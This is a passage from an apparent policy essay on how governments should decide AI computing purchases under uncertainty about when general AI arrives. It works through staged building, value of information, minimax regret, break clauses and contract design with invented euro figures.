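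An official who discounts a lab's forecasts should still give them some weight, and how much should depend on the question. A lab has seen its next model and may know a good deal about what that model will be able to do in six months. It knows much less about 2032, which depends on discoveries nobody has made and on money that investors may not provide. An official could reasonably give a likelihood ratio of 4 to a lab's forecast about its next release and 1.2 to its forecast about the next decade.

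Governments can also learn some of what only the labs know. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The companies must document certain information, the Commission can interview their staff during investigations, and it has set up a channel for whistleblowers. These powers exist to enforce safety law, and using them to decide what to buy would stretch them beyond that purpose. A buyer has more freedom to set terms. A ministry about to spend £500 million with a lab can require the lab to give independent testers access to the unreleased model its sales pitch relies on, under an agreement to keep the results secret.

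A lab may have a fair reason to refuse, since rivals could learn from the results. But a lab with an impressive model has more to gain from showing it to a large customer, so a refusal should lower the official's estimate a little.

### What the checks cost

Checks take time, and delay can be expensive. H100 rents rose by nearly 7 per cent a month in the winter of 2025–26. At that rate, a six-week review of a £10 million rental would add about £1 million to the bill, which is a lot to pay if the order goes ahead unchanged.

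Most purchases don't need a review, because the forecast would not change the decision. A hospital that wants software to write up doctors' notes can test the software. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to match the effort they put into a business case to the proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. The department's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) had accepted that its guidance had become too long and complicated, and promised to shorten it radically. Adding six new requirements to every purchase that mentions AI would repeat that mistake.

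The same review process found a weakness that matters more for general AI. HM Treasury's follow-up, *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, lists "ineffectiveness at assessing transformational change" among the problems the Treasury is trying to fix. Ordinary appraisal works best when a project is small compared with the economy around it, so that the calculation can hold wages and prices constant. General AI could change both. Better evidence about when it will arrive would not tell officials how to value a supercomputer in an economy that nobody can describe, so they would need to give a range for that value as well.

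Officials can usually check the forecast behind a large purchase while they wait for other steps, such as legislative approval. By December 2026 the Pentagon's request for AI computing had been before Congress for more than seven months, long enough to commission several independent forecasts. A government could also review the forecast once a year for all departments, so that officials placing an urgent order for chips need only cite the latest figures.

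Officials who demand evidence only from people who predict general AI soon favour the government's existing plans, which also contain a forecast. A ministry that commits itself to train 20,000 translators over fifteen years, or signs a twenty-year lease on a call centre, is betting that AI will not soon do the work, so it should also have to give its probabilities and sources. In 2020 the EU settled a seven-year budget with 2050 in mind as the date for general AI, if von der Leyen remembered correctly, and nobody asked who had supplied that date.

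## How to spend when the date is uncertain

Two officials can study the same forecasts carefully and still disagree, with one giving early general AI a 20 per cent chance and the other 45 per cent. If the same purchase is best at both figures, they can approve it without resolving their disagreement. Before paying for another forecast, they should work out how far apart their estimates would have to be for them to prefer different purchases.

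### Three plans for one site

Suppose a government is considering a computing site large enough to train and run frontier models, but does not know whether demand on that scale will come soon, say by 2030. General AI would bring such demand, though other uses of AI could too. The government can build everything now, build nothing, or build in stages, starting with one hall and adding the rest if customers fill it. The table shows the country's overall gain or loss in billions of euros, using invented figures.

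| Plan | Demand comes soon | Demand does not come soon |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | +6 | −3 |
| Build in stages | +4 | −0.8 |
| Build nothing | −2 | 0 |

Building in stages earns less than building everything at once if demand comes, because some capacity opens late, but it leaves only one hall idle if demand doesn't come. Building nothing costs €2 billion if demand comes, because the country has to rent computing at shortage prices or go without.

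The expected value of a plan is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. If *p* is the probability that demand comes soon, the three plans are worth:

- everything: 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 3
- stages: 4*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*) = 4.8*p* − 0.8
- nothing: −2*p*

Building in stages is better than building nothing when 4.8*p* − 0.8 is greater than −2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.8 / 6.8, or about 12 per cent. Building everything is better than building in stages when 9*p* − 3 is greater than 4.8*p* − 0.8, that is, when *p* is above 2.2 / 4.2, or about 52 per cent. Between those two values stages are best, so they are the right choice for both the official at 20 per cent and the one at 45. An official who wrongly counted three lab heads as independent sources, and so got 46 per cent instead of 32, would still choose stages.

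HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) already requires British officials to calculate such thresholds for the plan they prefer. It calls the point at which an option stops being good value a "switching value". It also warns that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". Thresholds make this easier, because an official only has to decide whether the probability is above or below a given figure, such as 12 or 52 per cent.

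Expected value still depends on the payoffs, which may be harder to estimate than the probability. It also assumes that the government's choice does not affect the probability. According to the Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026), transformational projects "seek to change the very conditions on which forecasts are based". A huge site might attract the AI companies whose demand it was supposed to meet, in which case *p* would be higher if the government built everything than if it built nothing.

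### What a better forecast is worth

At a 40 per cent chance of early demand, building in stages is worth €1.12 billion. A government with perfect foresight would build everything if early demand was coming and nothing if it wasn't, which would be worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 0 = €2.4 billion on average. The difference, €1.28 billion, is the most any forecast could be worth for this decision. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed this way of pricing information in the 1960s.

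Real forecasts are worth much less. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not demand is coming. If it predicts early demand, the probability of early demand rises from 40 to 73 per cent and the government builds everything. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 14 per cent and building in stages is still best. Averaged over both results, the government can expect about €1.5 billion, so the study is worth about €0.38 billion. Officials would have to subtract whatever they lost by waiting for it.

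A forecast is no use to an official if it would not change the decision. Suppose, as before, that nine in ten lab heads would predict early general AI if it were coming and six in ten would do so if it were not, and treat this as a forecast of demand. Hearing a lab head make the prediction raises the official's estimate from 40 to 50 per cent, and hearing one decline to make it lowers the estimate to 14 per cent. Building in stages is the best choice at both figures, so the official would do the same without the forecast. The prediction matters more when the estimate is close to a threshold. An official who started at 45 per cent would move to 55 and switch to building everything.

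### The price of keeping a choice open

Building in stages is attractive because the government can decide about the second stage later, when it knows more. Economists call this freedom to decide later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, whose holder may buy a share at an agreed price but does not have to.

The right to decide later is worth more when the future is less certain. Suppose a site costs €3 billion and will be worth either €3 billion or €5 billion, with equal chances. Building now and waiting to find out both gain €1 billion on average, if we ignore what the site would have earned in the meantime. Now suppose the site will be worth either €1 billion or €7 billion. Building now still gains €1 billion on average, but a government that waits can choose not to build in the bad case, so it gains €2 billion on average.

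In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) applies this reasoning to a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a pilot or wait. Tewari finds that more uncertainty makes both piloting and waiting more valuable. A pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns from it is worth more than it costs. A government's first data hall should pass the same test, unless the computing it provides is worth the money anyway. If the operator's staff learn how to run the site but the ministry's staff learn nothing, the ministry has spent a lot and knows no more than if it had waited.

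Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to commit later, depending on how much of the future improvement an installed system can absorb without new investment. Leaving aside what the company learns from use, faster progress favours waiting when the chance that a later purchase will be worthwhile is greater than the share of the improvement that the installed system can absorb. An old accelerator gains nothing from better chips, but a building can house them, so there is less reason to delay the building.

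*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, gives a similar result. The model's planner may invest more cautiously when it is unsure how much work extra compute will automate. But the planner has no rivals, and private investors who fear losing to a competitor may be less cautious.

Real options analysis needs probabilities for later events, and HM Treasury warns that these can give the analysis "spurious accuracy". Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a series of decisions counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act, a limited loss and a meaningful decision to make later. A staged programme that no minister would dare to stop fails the last condition. Tewari's model leaves out competition, so the company can always buy later on the same terms, but a government buying chips in a shortage cannot rely on being able to do so.

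### Choosing without probabilities

Officials who refuse to estimate the probability that general AI will arrive early can use minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. Under the rule, officials choose the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

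If demand comes soon, building everything is best, and the regret would be €2 billion for building in stages and €8 billion for building nothing. If demand does not come, building nothing is best, and the regret would be €3 billion for building everything and €0.8 billion for building in stages. The largest possible regret is therefore €3 billion for building everything, €2 billion for building in stages and €8 billion for building nothing, so a government that wants to keep its largest possible regret as small as possible would build in stages.

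The rule's weakness is that it gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. Even if early demand had only a 1 per cent chance, following the rule would still mean building in stages, although building nothing would be about €0.7 billion better on average.

Britain's electricity system operator has used this rule, which it calls "least worst regret", to choose grid upgrades. In *CSNP*, a review for the operator, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on 32 combinations of upgrades in four possible futures. When they raised the cost of the winning combination by £10 million in one of those futures, a change of 0.04 per cent, a different combination won. The two were almost equally good, since their typical regrets differed by less than £0.4 million on a total cost of about £25 billion. The rule's fault here is that it selects a winner without showing how close the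 runner-up was.

Palmer and colleagues recommended robust Bayesian analysis instead, which tries many sets of probabilities and counts how often each plan comes first. After the £10 million change, the new winner came first in only 57 per cent of cases, which showed the planners that the choice was close.

This method can also mislead. If an analyst tried every probability of early demand from 0 to 100 per cent in the example above, building everything would be the best option in 48 per cent of cases and building in stages in 41 per cent. The analyst would then recommend building everything, but only because the test gave a 95 per cent chance of early demand as much weight as a 30 per cent chance. If the officials agree that the probability is between 15 and 50 per cent, building in stages is always best. They still need a view about the date, but it can be much less precise than a forecast.

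### When delay loses the place in the queue

The example so far favours building in stages partly because of its assumed payoffs. A government that builds in stages earns €4 billion if demand comes, but only if it can get chips and power for the second stage when it wants them. It might not have been able to get them during the chip shortage of early 2026.

If other buyers have taken the chips and power by the time the government wants to expand, building in stages might earn only €1 billion instead of €4 billion. At a 40 per cent chance of early demand, it would then lose €0.08 billion on average, while building everything at once would still gain €0.6 billion. The largest regret would rise to €5 billion for building in stages, against €3 billion for building everything at once. Both methods would now favour building everything at once, even though the probability of early demand has not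 changed.

At 40 per cent, spending in stages still has the higher expected value as long as it earns at least €2.7 billion when demand comes. A ministry in this position would do better to ask suppliers how long a second order would take than to commission another forecast of general AI.

Robust decision-making is a way to find such weaknesses before signing. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it in the early 2000s. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, then change the plan and test it again. In the example, the staged plan does badly when the queue is long. The obvious change is to pay a deposit on a later chip order and secure a grid connection for the full site, which holds a place in the queue without buying the chips.

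If this reservation costs €0.3 billion and works, building in stages earns €3.7 billion when demand comes and loses €1.1 billion when it doesn't. With a 40 per cent chance of demand, building in stages has an expected value of €0.82 billion, which is more than building everything. It remains the better plan as long as the reservation costs less than €0.52 billion.

| Version of the example | Result of stages if demand comes / does not | Stages are best between | Best plan at 40% |
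|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power available later | +4 / −0.8 | 12% and 52% | Stages |
| Place in the queue lost | +1 / −0.8 | 21% and 31% | Everything |
| Place reserved for €0.3 billion | +3.7 / −1.1 | 16% and 45% | Stages |

Robust decision-making needs a computer model of the plan and a long list of possible futures, and it can test the plan only against futures that someone put into the model. Palmer and colleagues thought it handled deep uncertainty well but rated it lower because it takes a lot of work and is hard to explain to the public.

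Sarma and colleagues recommend a simpler version that "does not require resolving the uncertainty about AGI timing". They ask officials to state which spending is useful on any timeline and which makes sense only on some. They also give a reason not to split a project into too many stages. Data centres and research programmes take years to build up, so stopping and restarting them whenever forecasts change is expensive.

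### Paying for the right to leave

Building in stages protects a government only if its contracts let it stop. A break clause lets the buyer end a contract early, usually for a fee. American federal contracts commonly allow the government to terminate for its own convenience and then pay for the work done and the cost of winding up. A draft agreement from EuroHPC JU (2022) for hosting a mid-range supercomputer has a section on termination by EuroHPC JU "for specific reasons" and another on liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for breaking the contract. A full break clause would go further by letting the buyer leave simply because it no longer needed the machine.

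HM Treasury treats cancellation fees as contingent liabilities, which are costs that arise only if a particular event occurs, and wants them included in the appraisal from the start. Planners can then compare a break clause with building in stages. In the first version of the example, the government could lease the whole site with a clause that cuts its loss from €3 billion to €1 billion if demand does not come. At a 40 per cent probability of demand, the lease is worth €1.8 billion before the cost of the clause. Building in stages is worth €1.12 billion, so the lease is better if the clause costs less than €0.68 billion.

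Whether the supplier will sell at that price depends on how likely it thinks early demand is. A supplier that also saw a 40 per cent chance would expect the clause to cost it 0.6 × 2 = €1.2 billion, and would refuse. One that saw a 90 per cent chance would expect to lose only €0.2 billion. A supplier with other customers for the chips could also accept less. Even so, officials may learn more about a company's expectations by asking the price of a break clause than by reading its public forecasts.

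### Newer chips for the same money

A hardware refresh right lets the buyer switch to newer chips during the contract. Suppose a ministry has agreed to spend €20 million a year on 10 million hours of accelerator time, at €2 an hour. In the third year, a chip arrives that is four times as fast and costs €4 an hour. If the ministry can spend the same sum on any chips the site offers, it can buy 5 million hours on the new chip and get twice as much computing as before.

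The EU's gigafactory contracts come close to this. In preliminary slides from June 2026, EuroHPC JU listed a "technology update" among the points to confirm before a site expands. In the final tender, it asked bidders for a separate price for each type of chip and said it would compare them using standard performance tests. The public authorities will therefore have a rate for converting hours on old chips into hours on new ones, which they could also use for swaps during the first five years. Governments seldom publish such contracts in full, so other buyers may already have a similar right.

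The right to change chips or suppliers is worth little if the buyer's software runs on only one system. Adra (2026), a European association for AI, data and robotics, asked in an open letter for precise interoperability rules at each layer of the gigafactories' software. It thought the risk of lock-in was highest in the layers that manage jobs, store models and serve them, where widely used open standards already exist. For chips, it asked only for documented interfaces, because hardware and software run faster when makers design them closely together.

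### Money that follows use

The timing of payments also affects how much a government can lose. Under a capital grant, the other form of support that EU law allows for gigafactories, EuroHPC JU would have paid upfront. Under the purchase contracts it chose, the operator can claim payment every quarter for services delivered, according to the June slides. But the tender describes these services as "procured and available", so the authorities will apparently pay for available time even if their researchers do not use it.

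The June slides included a partial remedy, letting the authorities resell the computing time they had bought. Suppose they pay €40 million a year for a site's computing time and need only half of it. If they can resell the other half at the price they paid, they lose nothing. But they are most likely to have spare time when demand is weak everywhere, and if the market price has halved, they recover only €10 million of the €20 million they paid for it.

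A contract could instead release money for the next stage only when public users have used, say, 70 per cent of the first stage's capacity for six months. The operator could meet that target by giving away time for low-value work, so the contract should also count the requests the operator had to turn down. The Pentagon similarly kept the right to decide on most of the money in its agreement with OpenAI after seeing some results.

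Capability is harder to use as a condition for spending. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials reconsider long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research. They advise against making such thresholds automatic "trip wires", because people disagree about what a threshold means even after AI has crossed it. OpenAI's "research intern" is an example of this disagreement.

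Lenders would prefer an automatic rule, since a bank cannot lend against money that a committee might not release. A government could give lenders some certainty and keep some flexibility by releasing a fixed sum automatically based on measured use, which an auditor can check, and reviewing the rest in light of what AI can do.

### Sharing a site

Several governments can split the cost of a site that none of them could fill alone. In the gigafactory tender, two states could together provide the €200 million of national money that a large site needs, with one giving, for instance, €120 million and the other €80 million. States that do not host a site, such as small countries, can also buy computing time at one.

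Sharing a computing site helps most when the partners need it at different times. For example, a weather service can use a machine that a tax office leaves idle at night. Sharing does much less to protect against a wrong forecast of when general AI will arrive, because a delay affects every partner. Each partner loses less money than if it had built alone, but the site is just as empty. A shared site is also harder to change, since every partner has to agree to expand or close it.

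### Power and people

Power lines and transformers keep more of their value through a delay than any other part of an AI site. HM Treasury has officials count the benefits of infrastructure over 60 years and discount them by 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30. If a grid connection comes into full use ten years late and then lasts as long as planned, its benefits are worth about 71 per cent of what they would have been (1 / 1.035¹⁰ ≈ 0.71).

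The EU has left the power supply and the buildings to the gigafactory consortia, which keeps public spending low. But a government that paid for the grid connection and kept the rights to it could offer it to another operator if the first one failed, or to a manufacturer if the AI boom ended. The government would have to limit how long the connection went unused, because housing and other projects may be waiting for the same power.

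Private companies may add power supply more slowly than the public would like. *AI for AI* (2026) models a developer of power stations who knows neither how fast data centres will grow nor when new plants will be finished. Each plant the developer completes can lower the market price of electricity, and with it the income from the developer's existing plants. A government that wants cheap power lacks this reason to hold back, though it can still overbuild, as Washington State's utilities did.

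Sarma and colleagues also include technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems among the investments that are worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Skilled staff are cheap compared with computers. A team of 100 specialists at €150,000 each would cost €15 million a year, less than an idle one-gigawatt data centre costs in a day. In the June slides, EuroHPC JU listed the effect on Europe's talent pool as a criterion for choosing gigafactories, but a consortium can score well on it without training any civil servants.

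Training takes time, so even this spending depends a little on the date. Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations would come too late if the shortest credible timelines are right. A government that takes those timelines seriously would have to hire people who already know how to test frontier models, and compete with the labs on salary to get them.
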